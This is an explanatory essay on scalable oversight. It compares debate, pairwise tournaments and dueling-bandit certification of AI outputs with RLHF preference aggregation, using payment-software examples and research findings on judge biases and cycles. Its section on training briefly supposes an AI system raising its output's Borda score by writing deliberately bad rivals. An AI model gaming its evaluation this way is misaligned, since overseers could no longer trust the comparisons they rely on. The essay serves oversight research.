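# Pairwise comparison and debate as ways to certify AI outputs under oversight

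## What does it mean to certify a robust winner?

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a weaker overseer, such as a person or a smaller AI model, supervise AI systems whose work the overseer cannot fully check alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The methods are still mostly limited to theory and small experiments, and the 2026 paper found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using them in production.

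Suppose a company asks an AI system for a change to its payment software, and the system writes four versions, W, X, Y and Z. The engineer who has to approve one could not have written any of them and has no time to read them line by line. Each version is a candidate. Once the engineer leans towards one candidate, every other version is a rival, including versions the system could have written but did not. The person or model that compares the versions is the judge.

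The simplest task for a judge is a pairwise comparison, which means choosing the better of two candidates. Comparing two solutions can reveal a mistake that is easy to miss in one alone. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, give the example of a competition problem about arranging seven numbers around a circle, where rotations count as different arrangements. One AI-written solution gets 8. Another follows nearly the same steps but also multiplies by the seven rotations, and gets the correct answer of 56. Four of five AI judges who saw both solutions preferred the correct one, and the fifth saw no difference.

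Debate adds argument to the comparison. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which two AI systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides who wins. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work for software. One AI system writes the code, and a second reviews it and claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first system traces through the function and cites a library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the servers run a different version of the library. The judge can now check that one fact without reading the rest of the code.

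### The table of win probabilities

A judge will not always answer the same question the same way, so "W beats X" needs a probability attached. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, work in the standard mathematical setting for this, which goes by the name of dueling bandits. For every pair of candidates $i$ and $j$ there is a fixed but unknown probability $p_{i,j}$ that the judge prefers $i$, with $p_{i,j} = 1 - p_{j,i}$. Each comparison is an independent draw with that probability. For the four versions of the payment software, an invented table might look like this, where each entry is the probability that the row beats the column:

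| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | – | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| X | 0.20 | – | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.40 | – | 0.65 |
| Z | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.35 | – |

A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every rival head to head, each with probability above one half. W qualifies. There can be at most one such candidate, and there may be none, since the judge's preferences can run in a circle. The margin is the Condorcet winner's worst result, less one half:

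$$\text{margin}(W) = \min_{j \neq W} p_{W,j} - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.52 - 0.50 = 0.02.$$

Wang and Ding call the same quantity the "minimal winner gap". If the company wants a margin of at least 0.10, W fails despite its strong results against X and Y, because it would have to beat every rival with probability 0.60 or more and it beats Z with probability only 0.52. Someone who looked only at overall scores could easily miss this near-tie, because W's average is 0.67 and Z's is the lowest of the four.

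A margin of 0.02 is small enough that if the judge compared W and Z a hundred times, Z would come out ahead in about three such series out of ten. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) gives a more extreme example, a Condorcet winner that beats every rival with probability 0.51. Small errors in estimating the table can make such a candidate look like a loser, and the paper argues that in many cases a candidate with a better average would be preferable anyway.

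### Selecting and certifying

Certifying a candidate means showing that it meets a stated standard. Many procedures only select a candidate, which means they return one without showing that it meets the standard.

In Guan and Du's method, an AI model writes eight solutions to a problem, which then compete in a knockout tournament. Five AI judges decide each match, each assessing one aspect such as logical soundness, and the winner of the tournament is the output. The champion plays only three matches, so it never meets four of its seven rivals. If every judge abstains, chance decides the match. These limits don't make the tournament a bad way to select a solution. When Guan and Du redrew the brackets at random, the scores barely moved, and individual judges' preferences were free of cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) in 89 to 98 percent of the triples of solutions they checked. But winning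 the tournament is not by itself evidence that the champion would beat the four solutions it never met, let alone by how much.

A certificate records that the chosen output meets a specified standard, along with the assumptions behind that claim and the chance that it is wrong. For the payment software, it might record that W beats each of X, Y and Z with probability at least 0.60, under a procedure that errs at most 5 percent of the time, assuming that the judgements are independent and the judge's probabilities do not drift. The table above shows that the claim about W is false, so a sound procedure should usually end without issuing this certificate.

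A procedure therefore needs a way to end without declaring a winner. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) gives a subroutine that can do this. It uses a fixed budget of comparisons and returns a candidate with a yes-or-no flag. If the flag is "no", the main algorithm enlarges the budget and runs the subroutine again, stopping only when the flag is "yes".

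Assuming that a Condorcet winner exists can make it easier to identify one. Saad and colleagues point out that there are two ways to establish that W is the Condorcet winner. One is to show directly that W beats every other candidate, which here requires resolving its close match with Z, at 0.52. The other is to show that every other candidate loses to someone. X and Y both lose clearly to W, and Z loses to X nine times in ten, so if there is a Condorcet winner, it must be W. This avoids having to resolve the close match, but it depends entirely on the assumption that a winner exists. If the judge in fact slightly prefers Z to W, there is no Condorcet winner, and the argument would certify W anyway. The shortcut also doesn't measure W's margin, so it is no use to a company that requires a margin of 0.10.

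Voting researchers use "certificate" in a sense that involves no estimation. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025), in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports*, take the recorded votes as given and look for the smallest set of them that guarantees the winner whatever the other votes are. In one of their examples, four candidates are compared in pairs, with five votes on each pair and thirty in all. Under a rule that picks the candidate with the best worst result, nine votes are enough to guarantee the winner, three against each rival. A sceptic therefore has to check only those nine. But they guarantee only who won this count, not that the judge would choose the same winner next time. A candidate slightly weaker than a rival, with a 0.48 probability of winning each vote, still wins at least three votes out of five 46 percent of the time.

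### Winning and being correct

Everything so far concerns which version of the payment software the judge prefers, not whether that version works. The word "certify" tends to blur this distinction. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), for instance, treats debate as a way to certify that an AI system's answer is correct, with the judge deciding whether the transcript proves it. People ultimately want correctness certified, but even many comparisons support that only to the extent that the judge tends to prefer correct outputs.

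Irving and colleagues use a debate about where to go on holiday to show how a judge's preference can change with each statement even though the facts stay the same. One side proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the Alaska side says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The Bali side answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. If the debate stops early, the judge may confidently pick the wrong trip.

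In Guan and Du's experiments, the tournament champion was correct on about 40 percent of 93 problems from a Harvard–MIT mathematics competition when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions. This was the best result among the four selection methods they compared. One reason for the errors is that a tournament can't select a correct solution when all eight candidates are wrong. Another is that the AI judges made mistakes. When a correct solution met an incorrect one, the majority of judges preferred the correct one in 78 to 92 percent of matches, depending on the model and the subject.

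Errors of that kind are tolerable if they are scattered but much worse if they all point the same way. In the payment software example, suppose now that W relies on a library function that is documented as rounding amounts to the nearest cent, but the version on the company's servers drops fractions of a cent. W is then the only one of the four versions that does not work, because X, Y and Z do their own rounding correctly, though this makes them longer and clumsier. The judge trusts the documentation and W looks cleanest, so W beats each of the others with probability 0.90. That makes it the Condorcet winner with a margin of 0.40, and it easily passes the company's standard.

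More comparisons would not help here, because they would only make the 0.90 more precise, and that figure does not measure correctness. More judges would not help either if they had all read the same documentation. Guan and Du make a milder version of this point about their AI judges, noting that the classical argument for a majority being wiser than its members assumes independent errors, while language models share some of theirs. A debate could help, but only if the side arguing against W knows what is running on the servers or can find out.

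### What a robust winner has to survive

There is no agreed definition of a robust winner. Saad and colleagues note that researchers on dueling bandits already have several competing definitions of a winner, and adding "robust" multiplies them. From here on, a robust winner means a Condorcet winner that remains one under stated changes. For AI outputs, the changes that matter are noise in the judgements, altered judgements, new rivals, and a different judge.

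Pure noise is the mildest of these. Suppose the judge is distracted one time in five and then answers by coin flip. W's probability of beating Z falls from 0.52 to 0.516, and its probability of beating X falls from 0.80 to 0.74. Every probability moves towards one half without crossing it, so W is still the Condorcet winner, but by a thinner margin. In a finite record of judgments, a thin margin can be reversed by chance. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, measured this kind of fragility by adding random changes to rankings and tracking how fast the original winner's chances fell. They treated Formula 1 seasons as elections in which each race ranks the drivers. In some seasons, the champion lost the title 22 percent of the time after an average of five random swaps of neighbouring drivers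 across the whole season.

Counting altered judgements assumes the worst case, in which the changes fall where they do the most damage. If W leads Z by 52 judgements to 48, changing two of them produces a tie and W is no longer a Condorcet winner. W leads X by 80 to 20, so a tie there would take thirty changes. *On Elections with Robust Winners*, by Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind, defines a similar measure, the "robustness radius", as the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring candidates in the voters' rankings that unseats the winner. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory*, by Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2019), instead counts reversals of whole pairwise results, so its "margin of victory" differs from the margin defined above. If every reversal counts equally, W's narrow win over Z is as hard to overturn as its easy win over X.

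These choices change the conclusions. Shiryaev and colleagues found that the Borda rule, which gives points for every place in a ranking, is extremely robust in their worst-case sense, while plurality, which counts only first places, is fragile. They report that earlier work by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, using random mistakes, reached the opposite conclusion. Boehmer and colleagues also used random mistakes but measured the effect differently, and again found plurality the least robust. Calling a winner robust therefore means very little unless we specify the change and the measure.

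A certified winner may also lose its place when new rivals appear. Boutilier, Lang and colleagues, in *Robust Winners and Winner Determination Policies under Candidate Uncertainty*, call a winner robust if it wins whichever of the uncertain candidates turn out to be available. In their example with nine voters, four rank the candidates a, b, c; three rank them b, c, a; and two rank them c, a, b. Candidate a wins on first places, but if b, a losing candidate, drops out, c beats a by five to four. Pairwise majorities are more stable because a voter's preference between two candidates does not depend on which others are running. A fifth version of the payment software can therefore displace W only by beating it. But an AI system can always write another version, and a certificate covering X, Y and Z is no evidence about how W would compare with it.

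Guan and Du in effect tested a change of judge. They kept the same eight solutions to each problem and added a judge who preferred brevity, whose vote counted up to three times as much as any other judge's. On one set of competition problems, the selected solutions became 13 to 16 percent shorter. In chess, they added a judge who preferred aggressive play, and the tournament picked checks and captures 36 to 42 percent more often. The number of mathematics problems answered correctly fell by at most three in any setting, so the new picks were mostly no less correct than the old ones. A change of judge need not involve a mistake. If the engineer goes on leave and a colleague with a stronger preference for short code takes over, W's 0.52 against Z can drop below one half, and W is then no longer the Condorcet winner.

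## How does certifying one output differ from aggregating preferences in training?

Companies that train chatbots also face people who prefer different outputs without anyone being mistaken, and, as in certification, they work from pairwise comparisons. Their standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called annotators pick the better of two answers to a prompt. Training uses many such picks to make a model more likely to give answers that people like. The answer that training favours often beats its rivals head to head, but an example with five annotators shows that it can lose to one of them.

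### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has two stages, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in detail. The first stage fits a reward model, a function that gives each answer a single number, its reward. The usual link between rewards and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If answer $y$ has reward $r(y)$ and answer $z$ has reward $r(z)$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ is

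$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change it.

Fitting means finding the rewards under which the annotators' actual choices would have been most likely. This is the same as minimising the loss

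$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{(y^+,\, y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\Big),$$

where each term is one comparison, $y^+$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y^-$ is the other one. A comparison adds little to the loss if the preferred answer already has a much higher reward, and a lot if it has a much lower one. In practice a neural network computes the rewards, so that it can also score answers that no annotator has seen.

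The second stage changes the language model itself. A model's policy, written $\pi$, is the probability with which it gives each possible answer to each prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the policy before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy has drifted from it. The number $\beta$ sets how cheap drift is. If training reached the exact optimum, the new policy for a given prompt would be

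$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

A small lead in reward can therefore have a large effect on behaviour. A lead of 0.3 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 1.35 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 20 when $\beta$ is 10.

### Why the reward follows the Borda score

If every annotator had the same rewards and differed only by Bradley–Terry noise, enough comparisons would recover those rewards. When annotators disagree for other reasons, the fit still has to combine their preferences into one number per answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it does this by Borda score. An answer's Borda score is its average probability of beating a rival drawn from the comparison pool, the set of answers that annotators compare. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation here to a 1929 paper by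 Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

The theorem needs two idealised assumptions. There is unlimited data, so that the probability $p(y,z)$ that a random annotator prefers $y$ to $z$ is known exactly for every pair. And the reward is unrestricted, so each answer can have any number whatever the others have. Take a pool of $n$ answers to one prompt, with all pairs equally common. The loss becomes

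$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} p(y,z)\, \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - p(y,z)\Big] = 0.$$

Moving the $p(y,z)$ terms to the other side and dividing by $n-1$ gives

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

The fitted model thus gets every answer's average win rate exactly right, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. To compare two answers, add a term for $y$ against itself, which is $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$:

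$$(n-1)\,\text{Borda}(y) + \tfrac{1}{2} = \sum_{z} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

The sum on the right now runs over the whole pool, so it is the same function of $r(y)$ for every answer, and it rises whenever $r(y)$ rises. An answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. An answer that always wins would have an infinite reward, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't change the ranking.

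### Five annotators and three answers

Suppose three annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Each entry below is the share of annotators who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

| | A | B | C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

A beats both rivals by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B has the highest Borda score, because all five annotators put it above C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of the same pattern with favourite colours, where a majority prefers blue to red but red gets seven pairwise wins to blue's six. More generally, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that RLHF is not Condorcet consistent, meaning it does not always favour the Condorcet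 winner when one exists.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to this table, with C's reward set to zero, gives rewards of about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. These rewards imply that annotators prefer B to A 58 percent of the time, but annotators actually prefer A 60 percent of the time. The model also gives B an 82 percent chance of being preferred to C, which is too low, and A a 78 percent chance, which is too high. These errors offset the first one, so the averages match the table.

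The second stage can magnify the mistake. If the base model gives each answer a third of the time, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ gives B about 51 percent of the time and A 38 percent. With $\beta = 10$, B's share is about 95 percent. Without a penalty for drifting from the base model, the model would give B every time, because RLHF then picks the answer with the highest Borda score, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also points out.

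Removing C leaves only the comparison between A and B, which A wins three to two, so A has the higher reward. No annotator has changed their mind about A or B, and C would not have won if it had stayed.

Favouring B isn't obviously wrong, since B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of two people out of five. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability, which seems a reasonable aim for a chatbot that has to serve all five people. They also report the standard criticism that the rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. But if the task is to certify that an output beats its rivals, B fails because A beats it.

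The Borda score also gives annotators a reason to lie. The three who favour A could claim to prefer C to B. B's score would then fall to 0.4, and A would win with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can influence RLHF in this way. This lie would not affect a certificate that relies only on A's own matches, but lies about A still could.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

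Developers often simplify the data before fitting by recording only the majority winner of each pair, so a vote of three to two looks the same as a vote of five to nothing. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this changes the voting rule. Every probability in the table becomes one or zero, and an answer's average win rate becomes the share of its head-to-head contests that it wins. Ranking answers by their number of wins is the Copeland rule. In the example, A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A now gets the highest reward. A Condorcet winner always comes first under the Copeland rule because it wins all its contests.

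*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward-model training to finding Copeland winners, while the theorem above gives Borda scores. This apparent conflict probably arises because the paper's example counts each pair as a win, a loss or a tie, and the two rules give the same ranking on such data.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites Xiao and colleagues (2025), who found that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. A single label is trivially its own majority, but it may not match the majority of everyone else. If one of the five annotators is picked at random to compare A with B, and a second random pick compares A with C, both labels favour A only 36 percent of the time.

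Developers can also change the rule by changing the loss function. *Differential Voting* (2026) tests losses meant to reproduce either the Copeland rule or the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. Whatever the loss, majority labels have a serious drawback for certification because they discard the size of each win, which is needed to calculate the margin.

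### When the reward is a neural network

Real reward models violate the assumption of an unrestricted reward, because one set of parameters has to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Luise Ge and co-authors (2024) for the simple case where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. Even if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the fitted reward can rank them the other way round, because the weights that best fit the bulk of the comparisons may get that pair wrong. This can't happen with unrestricted rewards, because the answer everyone prefers always has the higher Borda score.

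More detailed features help only up to a point. In an example from Dong and colleagues, annotators prefer one answer to another two times in three, but both answers have identical features, so the model has to give them the same reward and predicts an even split. More detailed features let the model distinguish the answers, but they also expose more conflicts between comparisons that no single set of rewards can satisfy. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the overall fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

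Certifying one output from a short list avoids this problem because the judge can compare W directly with each rival, so no model has to infer the result from comparisons of other outputs.

### Near-duplicate outputs

Removing C changed the reward ranking of A and B, and adding copies can do the same, even when annotators express no new opinion about A and B. Suppose we add three near-copies of A to A, B and C, and annotators have no preference among the copies. A's Borda score becomes 0.54 and B's 0.52, so A now ranks above B. If we instead add a second copy of C, B's score rises to 0.8 and A's stays at 0.6.

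Near-copies are common in training data because language models tend to produce many variants of a few basic answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward fitting is not robust to them. They call a method robust if, for any chosen tolerance, adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes the rewards by no more than that tolerance. Their remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool, so near-copies split a weight between them. In a toy case with answers at three corners of a square, adding a fourth answer beside one of them changed the weights of the other two by less than 0.04.

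Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played the part of annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard fitting gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but art came first after they added near-copies. The weighted method gave about the same rewards both times. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but they say that it does not show how common the problem is, and that an ordinary request to describe Paris might not produce such distinct groups of answers.

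The remedy also assumes that people value similar answers similarly. That is plausible for descriptions of Paris but much less so for software, where two versions of a payment program may differ by a single character and only one of them may work.

Near-copies cause a different problem for certification. Copies of C do no harm, because A beats each of them as easily as it beats C. But if the judge can't choose between A and a near-copy of A, then A no longer beats every rival, and its margin is zero. Anyone could block A's certificate by resubmitting A with a variable renamed. Counting near-copies as one candidate would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which differences are harmless, and for code this may be as hard as checking the code.

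### The two tasks side by side

Voting theory is useful for both certification and RLHF, but it doesn't describe either exactly. Certification differs from both RLHF and an election. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) examines how RLHF differs from an election and how that affects well-known voting results.

| | Aggregating preferences in training | Certifying one output |
|---|---|---|
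| What it produces | A policy for answering many prompts | One output for one task, with a record of the evidence |
| What disagreement usually means | People have different values | The judge makes errors |
| Which rivals matter | The average rival in the pool | The strongest rival |
| What kind of guarantee it seeks | The method has good general properties | This output meets a stated standard, with a stated chance of error |

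Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model must generalise to new answers, new prompts and people who never took part in the labelling. A certificate for W does not need to generalise in any of these ways, and it would not show whether the company's next software change is sound. However, the company will release only one version of its payment software and needs that version to be sound, whereas a chatbot that occasionally gives a bad answer may still be a good chatbot.

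The same vote count can mean different things depending on what the disagreement represents. In the earlier example, A beat B by three votes to two. If the five annotators are the only people whose preferences count, then a majority prefers A and more data would add nothing. If the votes are five readings from one unreliable judge, they provide almost no evidence that A is better.

Often, we can't tell from the data which situation applies. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per annotator can't distinguish a population where everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing views, but two comparisons per annotator can under some conditions. An overseer could try something similar by giving the same judge the same pair twice. If the judge's answers change, part of the disagreement is noise. If they don't, the judge may have firm values or may be making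 the same mistake each time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't available to the reward model. One kind is random error, which can be fairly harmless. They proved that if the error is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the fitted reward ranks answers by their average value to annotators. Differences in what people need are more harmful. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which is a small gain for the majority but a large loss for the students who need the money.

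Hidden context can also come from the instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied an Anthropic dataset in which people were asked to pick the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They tested reward models fitted to this data on jailbreaks, prompts designed to extract harmful answers. A model fitted to both halves gave the harmful answer a higher reward than a safe one on 25 percent of the prompts, compared with under 4 percent for a model fitted only to the harmlessness data. Their alternative method estimates a range of rewards for each answer. Judging answers by the bottom of that range cut the 25 percent figure to 13 percent but lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68 to 66 percent. Someone certifying an output faces the same risk if two judges have different ideas of what "better" means.

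If disagreement reflects values, preserving it may be better than settling it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a small set of weighted reward functions. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B, functions with about 60 percent of the weight should score A higher. Developers can train a policy on each function and let users choose among the policies. That may suit a chatbot, but an engineer who can release only one version of the payment software still has to choose which one.

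The two tasks conflict most directly over rivals, the next row of the table. B's lead in the five-annotator example comes entirely from its five-to-nothing win over C, the weakest answer. An average rewards such wins, so an AI system that supplies both an output and its rivals could raise the output's Borda score by writing bad rivals. This would not raise the margin, which depends only on the output's worst result.

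The guarantees also differ. Results about training mostly concern the method, such as whether it respects unanimous preferences, whether near-copies affect it, and how much value it can lose in the worst case. For the worst-case loss, Halpern and colleagues report bounds by Paul Gölz and co-authors (2025), where $\eta$ measures how sharply annotators' choices respond to differences in value. For large $\eta$, an answer chosen by the Bradley–Terry reward alone can be worse for people on average than the best available answer by a factor of about $\eta$ or more. No method that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a factor better than about $\eta/2$. These results help someone choose a training method, but an engineer can't use them to determine whether W beats Z.

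The word "certification" can also refer to certifying a method rather than a single output. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, discuss attempts to certify auction rules learned by a neural network, by proving that bidders can't gain by misstating what an item is worth to them, whatever the bids are. Such a proof would cover every auction run under the rule, but it would not show that a particular sale went to the right bidder.

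### Where the contrast weakens

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, both tasks lead to the same output. $P(y \succ z)$ is above one half exactly when $y$ has the higher reward, so the output with the highest reward beats every rival and is the Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* also makes this point, and adds that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do well against its strongest opponent, would reach the same output. However, a high reward does not certify an output, because the reward is fitted and its lead may be small. W's 0.52 chance of beating Z corresponds to a reward lead of only 0.08, which a small error in the fit could reverse.

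The tasks also merge when developers use debate verdicts as rewards in training. In the payment software example, a judge who trusted out-of-date documentation preferred the one version that didn't work. That mistake leads to one bad release in a single certification, but as a training reward it would teach the model to rely on the same documentation whenever it writes similar code. The developers would have to worry about whether the judge can pick the right side and about everything in the training column of the table, including which answers are in the pool.

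Overseers may also disagree about values when certifying a single output. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest that people may share a standard for aims such as safety. People probably also share one for whether payment software adds up correctly. But suppose the company must choose whether to round half-cents in its own favour or the customer's. If 60 percent of its reviewers favour the customer, a certificate for the customer-friendly version would have to identify the reviewers whose views it reflects, because a different panel could reasonably choose the other version.

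## What if no output beats all the others?

An output can be certified as a Condorcet winner only if there is one. Suppose three overseers have to approve one of three new versions of the payment software, A, B and C. The first overseer ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever version they approve, two of them prefer the same alternative. Each overseer's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their votes are combined.

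A single judge can produce the same cycle by ranking the versions on three criteria and preferring, in each pair, the version that does better on more of them.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest failed tests | A | B | C |
| Readability | B | C | A |
| Speed | C | A | B |

Output A beats B on tests and speed, B beats C on tests and readability, and C beats A on readability and speed. The judge would give the same answers every time, so further comparisons would only confirm the cycle. Guan and Du's tournament also decides each match by a vote over several aspects, and such a vote can produce a cycle even if the judgments on each aspect don't.

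A judge who scored the versions on each criterion and added up the scores could not produce a cycle, because at least one version must have the highest total. But someone would have to decide how many failed tests a gain in speed is worth. A reward model can't represent a cycle either, because it also gives each version a single number. All three versions have the same Borda score in the three overseers' votes, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal rewards and predicts an even split on every pair, although the overseers actually split two to one on each.

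### How likely cycles are in theory

Cycles are fairly rare with only three outputs. If three overseers each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, they would produce a cycle one time in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* considers every way of dividing a large population among the six rankings, and finds by simulation that about 6 percent of these divisions give a cycle.

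The same paper proves that, for any fixed number of annotators (at least three), the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. A Condorcet winner can still exist when there is a cycle. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them, with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51.

For certification, the more important result is about the winner itself. With $m$ annotators and $n$ responses, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like

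$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil},$$

where $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ is half of $m$, rounded up. For three annotators this is $n^{-1/2}$, so a list four times as long has roughly half the chance of containing a winner. For five annotators it is $n^{-2/3}$, and for any even number it is $n^{-1}$. Among panels with an odd number of annotators, larger ones therefore make the chance fall faster as the list grows.

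These results assume that each annotator strictly ranks all the responses and that the rankings are independent draws from the same distribution. In the simplest case, every ranking is equally likely. The more general case is the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator's first choice is drawn with probability proportional to weight, the second is drawn the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed limits however many responses there are. Suppose one response has ten times the weight of every other. An annotator prefers it to any given rival 91 percent of the time, but a majority of three annotators prefers the rival in about 2 percent of contests, so the response loses to two or three out of a hundred rivals on average.

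The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for certification. In the Luce model, the probability that a random annotator prefers one response to another depends only on their two weights, as in the Bradley–Terry model. These probabilities therefore never form a cycle, and unless there is a tie, the response with the largest weight beats every other with probability above one half. The cycles arise because a small panel votes on an ever longer list of responses. They are real if only the panel's own views count, but if the votes are readings from one noisy judge, more readings would eventually be enough to identify the winner. The theorem's limit on the weights also excludes a case that matters a great deal for software, where one version works and the others are so bad that hardly anyone would choose them.

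### How often AI judges produce cycles

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI judges are non-transitive, meaning that their three verdicts on three models' answers to the same instruction do not fit together, for example because A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. They used 20 language models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a public benchmark that includes information searches and coding problems. The judges were two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order. Xu and colleagues averaged the results and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

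When comparing outputs from four sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo made non-transitive judgments on 4.0 to 8.5 percent of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 20.9 to 22.9 percent. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three models were about equally good.

Most of these cases are not cycles. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.53, A to C with probability 0.515, and C to B with probability 0.515. These preferences fit the ranking A, C, B, but under the tie rule A beats B and C ties with both, which counts as non-transitive. When Xu and colleagues dropped the tie rule, the rates fell to between 0.25 and 2.9 percent for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.25 and 2.0 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These lower rates are the better guide to whether a Condorcet winner exists, although near-ties would still prevent certification that requires a margin.

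The low rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo is not evidence of good judgement. On more than 96 percent of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed its preference in at least one of the three comparisons. Xu and colleagues suspect that once they had averaged over both orders, other fixed biases decided the outcome, such as a preference for long answers. Such a bias would keep the rate low, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle.

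Presentation order also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency. When it compared the three most similar models, its preferences were non-transitive on 68 instructions, and only one of these was among the 217 instructions where order never changed its preference. Showing both orders and averaging the results, rather than picking one order at random, cut its rate of non-transitivity by 17 to 44 percent. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly raised the rate.

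Changes to the prompt helped much less. A checklist of yes-or-no questions reduced GPT-4-Turbo's 68 cases to 64. Asking it to reason step by step before deciding increased them to 153, though it also made the model less sensitive to order. Xu and colleagues conclude that letting the judge declare ties makes things worse, but the effect was mixed by their main measure. With step-by-step reasoning, allowing ties lowered the count from 153 to 144 without a checklist and raised it from 177 to 193 with one.

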